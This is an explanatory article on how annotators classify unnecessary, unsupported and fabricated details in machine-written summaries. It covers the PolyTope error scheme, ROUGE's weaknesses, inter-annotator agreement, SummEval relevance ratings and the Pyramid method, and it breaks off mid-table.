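# Unsupported and Unnecessary Details in Machine-Written Summaries: How Annotators Classify Them and What the Classifications Show

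## Three questions to ask of every detail in a summary

Automatic summarisation condenses a text, called the source, into a shorter one that keeps its main information. Large language models now do this fluently, but their summaries can still contain details that should not be there. Such a detail may be correct but trivial, true but absent from the source, or invented. To find out how often each kind occurs, researchers ask annotators to read the summary against the source, mark the questionable details and assign each one to a category.

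How much can go wrong in a summary depends first on how the system writes it. An extractive system assembles passages from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive system writes new sentences and may use words that the source does not contain. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) points out that copying ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, while paraphrase and generalisation require abstraction. It also gives an example of an abstractive error. In a news story, Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, is confident that the new administration can thwart criminals. An early abstractive model wrote that he was confident the administration could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

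No extractive system could have produced that sentence, because the source had nothing like it to copy. Extraction can still mislead, for instance when a copied "he" lands next to the wrong name. It cannot easily state something new, but it can easily include unimportant details. In *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested four extractive systems with PolyTope, a scheme that scores unnecessary details and fabrications separately. They counted hundreds of unnecessary details and no fabrications.

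### One article, five details

Take an invented news item about a real railway bridge in Scotland:

> High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours on Tuesday morning, the rail operator said. Nobody was hurt. Engineers checked the track before the first train crossed at 11 a.m. About 2,000 passengers travelled by bus instead. A café at Dalmeny station handed out free tea.

And suppose that a system returns this summary:

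> High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours on Tuesday. A station café handed out free tea. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's bridge, which opened in 1890, reopened at 2 p.m.

An annotator can ask three things about each detail:

- Does the source support it? A detail is *faithful*, or supported, if the source states it or a reader can infer it from the source. Paraphrase counts as support.
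- Is it true? A detail is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not it appears in the source.
- Is it worth including? A detail is *salient* if it is important enough to belong in a summary of this source for its intended reader.

| Detail in the summary | Supported? | True? | Worth including? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High winds closed the bridge for three hours on Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported and salient |
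| A station café handed out free tea | Yes | Yes | No | Unnecessary detail |
| The bridge opened in 1890 | No, absent from the source | Yes | Arguable | True but unsupported detail |
| The bridge is Brunel's | No, absent from the source | No | No | Fabricated detail |
| The bridge reopened at 2 p.m. | No, the source has 11 a.m. | No | The reopening time may be, but not a wrong one | Contradiction of the source |

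A reader who has only the article cannot tell that the opening date is right and the name of Brunel is wrong. An encyclopaedia confirms that the bridge opened in 1890 but lists its designers as John Fowler and Benjamin Baker. The reopening time can be rejected from the article alone, which contradicts it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a detail that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and one that the source can neither confirm nor refute an extrinsic hallucination.

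A detail can also be supported by the source but false. If the reporter had got the day wrong, a summary that repeated "Tuesday" would be faithful but false. Some researchers, as Ji and colleagues note, treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes "factual" and "faithful" synonyms. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, judge factuality against the world and faithfulness against the source. Their usage is more helpful, if only because treating the words as synonyms leaves no way to describe the 1890 detail.

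Salience is harder to judge than the other two because it depends on the reader. A commuter who wants to know about trains doesn't need to hear about the free tea, but it could be the only detail that matters to the editor of a Dalmeny village newsletter.

### What a single score hides

The score an evaluator gives this three-sentence summary depends on what counts as a pass. If the evaluator is scoring "accuracy" and accurate means supported, two of the five details pass. If accurate means true, three pass. If the evaluator is scoring "quality", and so counts only details that are both supported and worth having, one passes.

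The reverse problem, in which different errors get the same score, is probably worse because nobody notices it. A summary with the sentence about the wind and one bad detail gets one out of two on a quality scale that gives a point for each good detail, whether the bad detail is the tea, Brunel, or the 2 p.m. reopening. But the tea only wastes a few seconds, while the wrong time could make a passenger miss a train. A developer also can't tell from the score alone whether a system tends to select content badly, as with the tea, or to add material from outside the article, as with Brunel, and these faults need different repairs.

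### Reference summaries and ROUGE

For most of the field's recent history, the usual single score has been ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. It measures how many words or word sequences the machine's summary shares with a reference summary, which is a human-written summary of the same source. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which balances precision (the share of the machine's words that match) against recall (the share of the reference's words that match).

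ROUGE can score a summary with a factual error above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains on Tuesday", and one system writes "High winds closed the Severn Bridge to trains on Tuesday". Nine of its ten words match, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Seven of its nine word pairs match, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.78. Another system correctly writes "Gales stopped rail traffic over the Forth Bridge on Tuesday", but only five of its ten words and three of its nine word pairs match, so it scores 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.33 on ROUGE-2. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about Apollo 11, in which a wrong answer outscores a correct one that uses synonyms. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) notes that small factual changes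 "may be drowned out" by the overlap in everything else.

This happens with real systems too. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. In one model's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor, so the first name, the party and the outcome were all wrong. That summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 38.4 that the best of the study's five systems averaged over 500 articles. A summary of the same article with the right name and the right event scored 66.7, so ROUGE-1 did rank those two summaries correctly.

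Across many summaries, ROUGE scores seem to be almost unrelated to factual errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) reports correlations from −0.19 to 0.14 between three ROUGE variants and three types of error, where 0 means no linear relation. Summaries with more hallucinations (content that the source does not support) tended to score slightly higher. One likely reason is that the human references also contained outside knowledge.

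ROUGE has two weaknesses as a rough test of salience, even though the writer of the reference has chosen what matters. First, the words "free tea" and "Isambard Kingdom Brunel" are equally absent from a sensible reference, so both lower precision in the same way, and the score does not distinguish an unnecessary detail from a fabricated one. Second, human summaries of the same article differ a good deal. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each and scored every summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L score was 28.5 out of 100. They also found that the ranking of systems by ROUGE often changes with the choice of reference.

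ROUGE is still widely used despite this. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, report that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used it, and that 69% used no other kind of metric. For 2023 and 2024, Casola and colleagues found it in 79% of the summarisation papers at three conferences.

The case for comparing with a reference has also weakened for another reason. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that a machine text's distance from a human one is not a sensible measure of quality if the machine's text may be better. Three graduate students who rated summaries for Casola and colleagues already gave those by Claude 3.5, a 2024 model, marks equal to or above those of the human-written summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Reiter sees evaluators turning instead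 to language models as judges and to knowledgeable people who annotate specific problems in a text.

### Spans and agreement

To annotate a specific problem, an annotator marks a span, the exact stretch of words at fault. Maynez and colleagues define a hallucinated summary as one that contains at least one run of consecutive words that the source does not support. The last sentence of the Forth Bridge summary contains a fabrication ("Isambard Kingdom Brunel's"), a true but unsupported detail ("which opened in 1890") and a contradiction ("reopened at 2 p.m."), so a single label for the whole sentence would again merge three different problems.

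Annotators make mistakes and have opinions, so a study normally gives the same items to several people and reports how far they agree. Raw percentages flatter them. Suppose two annotators label 100 details. Both call the same 85 supported and the same 5 unsupported, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the details supported, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance:

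κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

If each annotator had called half of the details unsupported, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. So kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if the annotators disagree on no more items than they would when errors are common.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items, and can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 on a rating scale as worse than one between 4 and 5. Alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 details above, it is about 0.45. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are often called "moderate", but this rule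 of thumb is based on little more than its inventors' opinion. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, for example if they both believe that Brunel built the Forth Bridge.

### The two news datasets behind the early studies

Most early error counts come from summaries of news articles in two collections, which differ in ways that affect the counts.

CNN/DailyMail was first built to test machine reading comprehension. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, each with bullet points summarising parts of the story. They blanked out a name in a bullet point and had the model fill it in. Later researchers joined the bullet points, or highlights, into a reference summary of three or four sentences.

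XSum, short for "extreme summarization", is the work of Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*. They gathered 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. A BBC article opens with an introductory sentence, typically by the journalist who wrote the piece. Narayan and colleagues separated that sentence from the article and used it as the reference, leaving the rest as the source. Their own comparison of the collections gives these figures:

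| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference length, words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average reference length, sentences | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Single words in the reference that are not in the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Word pairs in the reference that are not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| ROUGE-1 score for copying the article's opening | 29.2 | 40.7 | 16.3 |

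The highlights do not simply copy sentences from the articles, as Hermann and colleagues stressed, but they stay close enough to the text for copying to score well. Grusky and colleagues (2018), in *Newsroom*, found a strong bias towards extraction in the highlights. In tests by See and colleagues, the first three sentences of an article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, while their best abstractive model scored 39.5. The highlights are also not especially good summaries. Casola and colleagues note earlier complaints about extraneous facts and pointers to other articles, so some of these references contain unnecessary details themselves.

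Copying hardly works on XSum, so a system has to write something new. Because the collection removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference summary, any fact that the journalist put only in that sentence is missing from the source. The reference for the Goldsmith article, for example, gives the election year, 2016. The year is correct, but it is a hallucination by the definition of Maynez and colleagues because it does not appear in the article that the systems had to summarise.

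## PolyTope, a scheme that scores unnecessary details and fabrications separately

Huang and colleagues designed PolyTope to find out which kinds of mistake summarisation systems make on CNN/DailyMail articles, which ROUGE scores don't show. An annotator marks each faulty span, then picks the kind of fault from a list of eight and the part of the sentence it affects from another list of eight. A spreadsheet looks up how serious that combination is and deducts points. The free tea and Brunel's name in the Forth Bridge summary would go into different categories, but both would lower the same final score.

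### A translation scheme, adapted

PolyTope builds on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations that came out of an EU-funded project called QTLaunchPad. In *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, Mariana, Cox and Melby (2015) trace MQM mostly to the LISA QA model, an older scheme from the localisation industry. MQM is a catalogue of error types rather than a fixed test. Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2014) published the first results with it in *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis*. They describe more than 80 error types and expect any one project to use only a fraction. They sorted the types they selected into Accuracy, which covers how a translation relates to its source, and Fluency, which covers the translation as a piece of writing.

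An MQM rater marks an error, chooses its type and decides whether it is minor, major or critical. Each level has a weight that users can adjust. In an example from Mariana and colleagues, a text of about 100 words has two minor accuracy errors at one point each and three major fluency errors at two points each, so it loses 8 points and scores 92.

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that accuracy in MQM means correspondence between the two texts, not factual correctness in general.

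Huang and colleagues kept the two branches but had to change some of the types, because a translation should include everything in the source, while a summary should leave most of it out. In MQM, an Omission is any source content that the translation lacks. By that definition, almost all of a news article would count as an Omission from its summary, so PolyTope limits the term to key points. The definition of Addition changed even more, from content that is not in the source in MQM to unnecessary and irrelevant material from the source in PolyTope.

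Not everyone in summarisation adopted the new meaning. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) uses "Addition Error" for facts not grounded in the document, which is close to the MQM sense. Addition counts from different papers may therefore measure different kinds of error.

MQM classifies unwanted source material outside Accuracy. The draft list of issue types on the W3C page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, dated 2018, has a separate branch called Verity for text that does not suit its audience, such as a translated user guide that keeps unnecessary legal notices from the original. PolyTope puts this kind of fault under Accuracy, next to fabrication, which later caused problems for people who reused its data.

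### The eight issue types

The first five types in this table belong to Accuracy and the last three to Fluency. The station and button examples come from Huang and colleagues.

| Issue type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Unnecessary, irrelevant material from the source | The free tea in the Forth Bridge summary |
| Omission | A missing key point | A Forth Bridge summary that never mentions the closure |
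| Inaccuracy Intrinsic | Something from the source, misrepresented | The source puts a station 10 km from an exhibition centre and 3 km from a university; the summary puts it 3 km from the exhibition centre |
| Inaccuracy Extrinsic | Content that is absent from the source and factually incorrect | The summary says the station is "also known as Pittsburgh South Station", a name that does not exist |
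| Positive-Negative Aspect | A positive statement turned negative, or the reverse | "Push a button" becomes "don't push a button" |
| Duplication | Needless repetition of a word or a longer passage | Two sentences that both report the closure |
| Word Form | Wrong agreement, tense or other form | "The winds was high" |
| Word Order | Parts of a sentence in the wrong order | "Closed high winds the bridge" |

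Addition and Inaccuracy Extrinsic differ in where the material comes from, which an annotator can check by searching the article. They also require different kinds of judgement, because the annotator has to decide that the tea doesn't matter to call it an Addition, but has to check a fact outside the article to call Brunel an Inaccuracy Extrinsic.

### Syntactic labels and severity

Once the annotator has chosen an issue type, the second choice is a syntactic label:

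- **Subject:** whoever or whatever the event is about.
- **Object:** a noun or noun phrase affected by the action.
- **Predicate:** an action or change of state, usually a verb.
- **Number & Time:** figures, dates, hours, and words such as "tomorrow".
- **Place & Name:** places and addresses, and the names of people, fictional characters, works and companies.
- **Attribute:** a word, phrase or clause that modifies a noun.
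- **Function Word:** a preposition, article, auxiliary verb or determiner.
- **Whole Sentence:** a sentence complete in itself.

Huang and colleagues set the severity of each combination in advance, so the annotator doesn't choose it. A minor error leaves the summary usable and understandable, a major one makes it harder to use or understand, and a critical one makes it unfit for use. Subject and Object have identical entries, so they share a column here. A dash marks a combination that the scheme does not allow.

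| | Subject or Object | Predicate | Number & Time | Place & Name | Attribute | Function Word | Whole Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Critical | Critical | Major | Major | Major | Minor | Major |
| Omission | Critical | Critical | Critical | Major | Major | Minor | Critical |
| Inaccuracy Intrinsic | Critical | Critical | Critical | Critical | Major | Minor | – |
| Inaccuracy Extrinsic | Critical | Critical | Critical | Critical | Critical | Minor | – |
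| Positive-Negative Aspect | – | Critical | – | – | Critical | – | – |
| Word Order | – | Major | – | – | Major | Minor | – |
| Word Form | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor | – |
| Duplication | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major | Minor | Major |

PolyTope rates an error in a subject, object or predicate as critical, whether the detail is unnecessary or fabricated. It also rates a fabricated number, place, name or attribute as critical, but an unnecessary one as only major.

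Some of the entries are odd. An unnecessary subject is critical, but an entire unnecessary sentence is only major, even though it takes longer to read. A wholly invented sentence has no entry, so an annotator would have to mark its parts separately. A wrong function word is always minor, even if it would mislead passengers about which trains are running, as when a summary says trains *to* Edinburgh and the article says trains *from* Edinburgh.

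The first oddity may not matter much in practice. Huang and colleagues print the full score card of one system, SummaRuNNer. Of its 156 Additions, 114 were whole sentences and 42 were attributes, so all were major errors. For that system at least, every unnecessary detail received half the penalty that a fabricated number would have.

### The score, and a factor of two

The score is 100 minus the deductions per hundred words. Huang and colleagues give the ratio of deductions for minor, major and critical errors as 1:5:10. If those are the actual points, then

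Score = 100 × (1 − (1 × minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / number of words)

For example, a 60-word summary of the bridge article might include a sentence about the free tea and state that 40 trains were cancelled, a false figure that appears nowhere in the article. The tea is an Addition of a whole sentence, a major error that deducts 5 points. The 40 is an Inaccuracy Extrinsic in a number, a critical error that deducts 10. The summary scores 100 × (1 − 15/60) = 75.

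However, the published scores don't fit these deductions. Annotators found 112 critical, 140 major and 2 minor errors in the summaries by BART, the best of the ten systems. At the reported rate of 30 errors per thousand words, those 254 errors mean the summaries contained about 8,470 words. Deductions of 10, 5 and 1 add up to 1,822 points, which would give a score of about 78.5, but the published score is 89.37. Halving each deduction gives a total of 911 points and a score of about 89.2, and rounding in the error rate could explain the remaining difference.

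The gap is much larger for the worst system, a plain sequence-to-sequence model. It made 588 critical, 317 major and 38 minor errors, 943 in total. Its rate of 160 errors per thousand words implies about 5,890 words. The full deductions come to 7,503 points, more than one per word, which gives a score of about −27. Halving the deductions gives 36.3, close to the published score of 36.61.

Sample rows from the annotators' workbook also support this. A 60-word summary with two critical and two major errors scores 75.00, so those four errors carry a total penalty of 15 points rather than 30. An 84-word summary with six major errors scores 82.14, which makes the penalty 2.5 points for a major error. The penalty for a critical error must then be 5. By the stated ratio, a minor error should carry 0.5, although none of the sample rows contains one to confirm it. The imaginary summary with the tea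 and the 40 trains would therefore score 87.5 in the workbook, not 75.

Halving every deduction raises the systems' scores without changing their ranking. BART's score of 89 suggests that it was close to perfect, but with full deductions the same errors would give it 78.5.

The weights are a convention. *LQM* (2026), a recent scheme for translations, uses almost the same formula with deductions of 1, 5 and 25, and stops the score from falling below zero. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of machine translation, dropped the critical level because raters' distinction between major and critical errors was likely to be highly subjective. PolyTope keeps the critical level but doesn't let annotators decide which errors belong in it.

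### Ten systems, 150 articles

Huang and colleagues drew 150 CNN/DailyMail articles at random and collected ten machine summaries of each, for a total of 1,500. Through a language service company, they hired three annotators with a background in linguistics, who went through training, a test and two pilot studies. Each annotator judged all ten summaries of 50 articles, so a strict annotator would have been strict with every system. The annotators didn't know which system had produced which summary, and their work was then cross-checked. Each summary took two and a half to four minutes, most of it spent reading.

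The systems predate today's large language models. Four are extractive. Lead-3 takes the first three sentences of the article, TextRank picks sentences that resemble many others in the article, and SummaRuNNer and BertSumExt are neural networks trained to select sentences. The other six are abstractive. The simplest, the sequence-to-sequence model ("seq2seq"), writes a summary word by word from a fixed vocabulary.

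| System | Addition | Omission | Inaccuracy Intrinsic | Inaccuracy Extrinsic | Duplication | PolyTope score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extractive* | | | | | | | |
| Lead-3 | 329 | 196 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 81.96 | 41.63 |
| TextRank | 272 | 309 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 77.07 | 33.81 |
| SummaRuNNer | 156 | 193 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 85.43 | 41.11 |
| BertSumExt | 160 | 185 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 86.03 | 42.69 |
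| *Abstractive* | | | | | | | |
| Seq2seq | 125 | 329 | 304 | 42 | 139 | 36.61 | 31.87 |
| Pointer-generator | 117 | 286 | 14 | 0 | 68 | 72.55 | 38.89 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 143 | 256 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 77.80 | 39.90 |
| Bottom-Up | 207 | 287 | 68 | 4 | 6 | 67.99 | 41.19 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 165 | 213 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 81.52 | 41.87 |
| BART | 135 | 115 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 89.37 | 43.28 |

The other three types hardly occurred. Annotators found six cases of Positive-Negative Aspect, two of Word Form and none of Word Order.

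The ten systems produced 1,809 unnecessary details and 46 fabrications, 42 of them from seq2seq. The choice of dataset probably explains much of the difference, since a system can do well on CNN/DailyMail by copying from the articles.

The raw counts also need adjusting for length. BART has more Additions than seq2seq (135 against 125), but it wrote far more text. The word counts implied by the error rates give about 16 Additions per thousand words for BART and about 21 for seq2seq.

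Weighting errors by severity can change which of two systems ranks higher. Lead-3 made 55 errors per thousand words and BertSumExtAbs made 48, but Lead-3 scored slightly higher because most of its errors were unnecessary details, which carry a small penalty.

Omissions are penalized heavily and probably account for most of the points that the better systems lost. For SummaRuNNer, the share can be calculated exactly from its score card. With 5 points deducted for a critical error and 2.5 for a major one, it lost 1,440 points, of which 960, or two thirds, were for omissions, 390 for unnecessary details and 90 for repetitions. Annotators found no factual errors in its summaries, though a reader who sees only its score of 85.43 could easily mistake that for a measure of factual accuracy.

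### Copying, coverage and pre-training

The abstractive systems differ in ways that let Huang and colleagues ask what each new technique had achieved.

A pointer-generator can copy a word from the article instead of generating one from its vocabulary. Its summaries had 14 intrinsic errors, compared with 304 for seq2seq, and no extrinsic errors, compared with 42. Repetition fell by half, from 139 to 68, although copying wasn't designed to reduce it. This was mostly because fewer words were repeated, while repeated sentences were about as common as before. Additions fell slightly, from 125 to 117, even though the pointer-generator's summaries were longer. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' plausible claim that copying introduces unnecessary details because the model tends to copy a long passage and fails to stop in time.

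Coverage records which parts of the article the model has already attended to and discourages the model from going back to them. It cut Duplication from 68 to 11 and Omission from 286 to 256, but Addition rose from 117 to 143. For example, one article described an exam about Arsenal football club that a fan had set for his girlfriend, and the model with coverage ended its summary with the exam's instruction that "calculators may be used". Huang and colleagues also found that adding coverage lowered the average score from 77.54 to 74.07 on articles where the plain pointer-generator had not repeated itself.

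They suspect that coverage pushes the model on through the article and makes it join pieces that don't belong together. According to one story, people had encouraged the Queen to wear a helmet when riding, but she was reluctant because of her hair. In the summary, she "has been encouraged to wear one because of her hair".

Bottom-Up selects promising words from the article, then writes the summary with a pointer-generator restricted to those words. It ranked fifth on ROUGE-1 and ninth on PolyTope, with 68 intrinsic errors. In a story about a fatal quarrel between neighbours in Brisbane, a court granted the accused man bail, but Bottom-Up wrote that the court had granted it to the man who died.

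The last two systems were trained on large amounts of other text before they learned to summarise. BertSumExtAbs has a pre-trained encoder, the part that reads the article. BART's developers pre-trained its reading and writing parts together to restore damaged text. BART had the fewest Omissions by a wide margin and only two intrinsic errors. It also drew on sentences throughout the article, while Bottom-Up and BertSumExtAbs tended to neglect the middle and the end.

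Huang and colleagues credit pre-training for this, partly because earlier work had found that the Transformer, the newer network design in these models, did not improve ROUGE by itself.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the systems differ in several ways, and nobody trained the same model with and without pre-training for this comparison.

### PolyTope against ROUGE

Huang and colleagues conclude that ROUGE is useful for ranking systems but weak at evaluating individual summaries. Across the 1,500 summaries, the correlation with the PolyTope score was 0.40 for ROUGE-1 and 0.32 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Across the ten systems' overall scores, it was 0.78 for ROUGE-1, 0.73 for ROUGE-2 and 0.52 for ROUGE-L.

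Even the ranking claim depends heavily on one system, seq2seq, which is last on both measures and far below the rest on PolyTope. Removing it lowers the correlation between ROUGE-1 and PolyTope from 0.78 to about 0.46, so ROUGE-1 is much less useful for ranking the remaining nine systems.

### True details without a category

Huang and colleagues also applied PolyTope to the 150 human-written reference summaries, which scored 96.41, with 63 Accuracy errors and no Fluency errors. They attribute the shortfall from 100 mainly to hallucinated content. For example, one reference said "on Wednesday" where the article said "on April 1". The reference lost points because naming the day required knowledge from outside the article.

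Neither Addition nor Inaccuracy Extrinsic covers a true detail that is missing from the source. If "Wednesday" is the right day, it is not an Inaccuracy Extrinsic, which has to be factually incorrect, or an Addition, which has to come from the source. The opening year of the Forth Bridge doesn't fit either category for the same reasons. An annotator who follows the definitions literally would leave "1890" unmarked and deduct nothing. One who stretches Addition to fit would deduct 2.5 points, and one who stretches Inaccuracy Extrinsic would deduct 5. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) lists PolyTope beside some later schemes that have a separate category for true but unsupported details.

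This gap makes the zeros in the extrinsic column harder to interpret. BART has no Inaccuracy Extrinsic errors, which means annotators found nothing both unsupported and false, but its summaries may still include true details that weren't in the article.

### Irrelevant or inconsistent?

Because PolyTope classifies Addition as an Accuracy error, unnecessary details counted as inconsistencies when other researchers used the annotations to test automatic fact-checkers. *SummaC* (2021) labeled a summary inconsistent if it had any of the five Accuracy errors, and only 6.6% of the PolyTope summaries were labeled consistent. A Lead-3 summary, copied word for word from the article, could be labeled inconsistent because one of its sentences was unimportant.

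*QAFactEval* (2021) reversed this for Addition and Omission, on the grounds that the summaries concerned were largely extractive and factually consistent. Tang and colleagues did the same and included Duplication. The relabeling seems clearly right, since an automatic checker should pass a sentence that is correct but trivial. It was possible only because PolyTope had recorded the error types separately and not just an overall score.

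### How much agreement is 0.86?

Huang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between annotators across 20 documents and take it as evidence that PolyTope greatly reduces subjective bias. *SummaC* gives no agreement figure for the whole dataset because each summary had a single annotator.

Correlation between scores is also a weak test of agreement. Suppose one annotator marks the sentence about the free tea as unnecessary, and another marks the sentence about the buses instead. Both deduct 2.5 points, so their scores are the same. Pearson correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference, so it can be perfect even if one annotator always scores ten points lower than the other.

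Studies that compare the marked words themselves find much less agreement. In the first MQM results, Lommel and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.30 for individual words in translations. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and their spans matched with an F1 of 0.34, or 0.20 if the error type had to match too. Neither study used PolyTope, and PolyTope's annotators may have agreed more closely, but the 0.86 can't be compared with these figures.

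Lommel and colleagues (2024) argue that such disagreement is inherent in language and matters less in larger samples. They consider analytic scores unreliable for samples under about 250 words. The sample summaries in the PolyTope workbook are 60 to 91 words long, whereas each system's total is based on thousands of words. The comparison between BART and seq2seq is therefore much more reliable than the score of any one summary.

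### The choice that remains

With fixed severities, annotators have one less subjective decision to make, but they still have to decide whether a detail is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues published guidelines and a decision tree with their data to help annotators choose labels.

The 84-word summary with six major errors shows how much a score can depend on that decision. It begins "tokyo ( cnn ) a bizarre and alarming discovery", and the annotator marked "tokyo", "bizarre" and "alarming" as three separate Additions. Each carried a 2.5-point penalty, the same as a whole unnecessary sentence. The other three errors were a leftover "cnn )", a passage about the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and a passage about something found on the roof of Japan's equivalent of the White House, which looks more like the news itself than a side detail. If the annotator had marked only the leftover and the Fukushima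 passage, the summary would have scored 94.05 instead of 82.14.

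## How annotators decide that a correct detail is unimportant

Whether a supported detail is worth including depends on the summary's purpose, length limit and reader. A ten-word summary of the Forth Bridge article, written for commuters, has room for little more than the closure, but a fifty-word one should probably also mention the replacement buses.

### How little readers agree

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how much people agree about what is important in an article. They gave each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, to five crowd workers. Each worker wrote a summary of whatever seemed most important and highlighted the sentences it drew on. In a second version using the same articles, the summary had to answer three questions that other workers had written in advance. For an article about an auction of the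 glowing letters from Yankee Stadium, the questions were when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when the letters first went up.

| Sentences per article highlighted by | Free choice | Three set questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one worker | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least four | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All five workers agreed on only about three sentences across the 100 articles when they chose freely, and on 25 when they used the questions. The share of highlighted sentences that a majority of workers agreed on rose from 12% to 31%.

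The numbers are low partly because each worker highlighted so few sentences. The table implies that workers with a free choice each highlighted about 1.6 sentences per article. If they had picked that many at random, a majority would have agreed on about 0.13 sentences per article, so the observed 0.63 is weak agreement but well above chance.

The questions also made the task more like a search than a judgement of importance. Annotators had to find the sentence about who owns the letters, but somebody still had to decide that the owner was worth asking about.

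### SummEval's relevance scale

The simplest procedure is to ask for a rating. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Relevance meant the selection of important content, and annotators were told to penalise "redundancies and excess information". The free tea should therefore lower the relevance score, while Brunel should lower the consistency score, which covers factual agreement with the source.

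A single detail can lower a summary's scores for both consistency and relevance. Annotators treated the pointers to other articles in some CNN/DailyMail references, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news", as hallucinations and marked the references down on both. This was reasonable, since the articles didn't contain the links. For relevance, the experts gave the reference with the Manchester United link 2.3, but the crowd workers gave it 4.4.

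A relevance rating also reflects both the unimportant content a summary includes and the important content it omits. Four systems appear in both SummEval and the PolyTope study, which counted these faults separately on other articles from the same collection. SummEval's experts rated BART highest for relevance (4.25), followed by Lead-3 (4.14), the pointer-generator (3.55) and Bottom-Up (3.38). Ranking the systems from fewest to most Omissions in PolyTope gives the same order, but Lead-3 had by far the most Additions. Four systems are too few to prove much, but the experts seem to have reacted more to missing content than to surplus content, despite the instruction.

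Agreement was modest at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha across the four scales of 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then re-examined their largest disagreements while able to see each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They still disagreed most on relevance and coherence. The crowd workers' average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the experts'.

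*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that SummEval's experts rank systems by relevance much more consistently than its crowd workers do, though the second round of annotation must have helped. Researchers still use the relevance scale. One prompt for language model judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) repeats SummEval's definition of relevance, including the sentence about what "annotators were instructed" to penalise.

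### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced a method in 2004 that measures importance without asking anyone to rate it. Several people summarise the same material, and annotators count how many of these reference summaries express each piece of information. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) calls each piece a Summary Content Unit and the count its weight. A unit is no longer than a clause, and its wording may differ from one summary to the next.

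Suppose four people summarise the Forth Bridge article:

> A. High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours on Tuesday. The first train crossed at 11 a.m.
>
> B. Strong winds shut the Forth Bridge to trains, and 2,000 passengers went by bus.
>
> C. Wind closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours. Nobody was hurt.
>
> D. Trains stopped crossing the Forth Bridge for three hours because of wind. About 2,000 passengers took buses.

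| Content unit | References | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed to trains | A, B, C, D | 4 |
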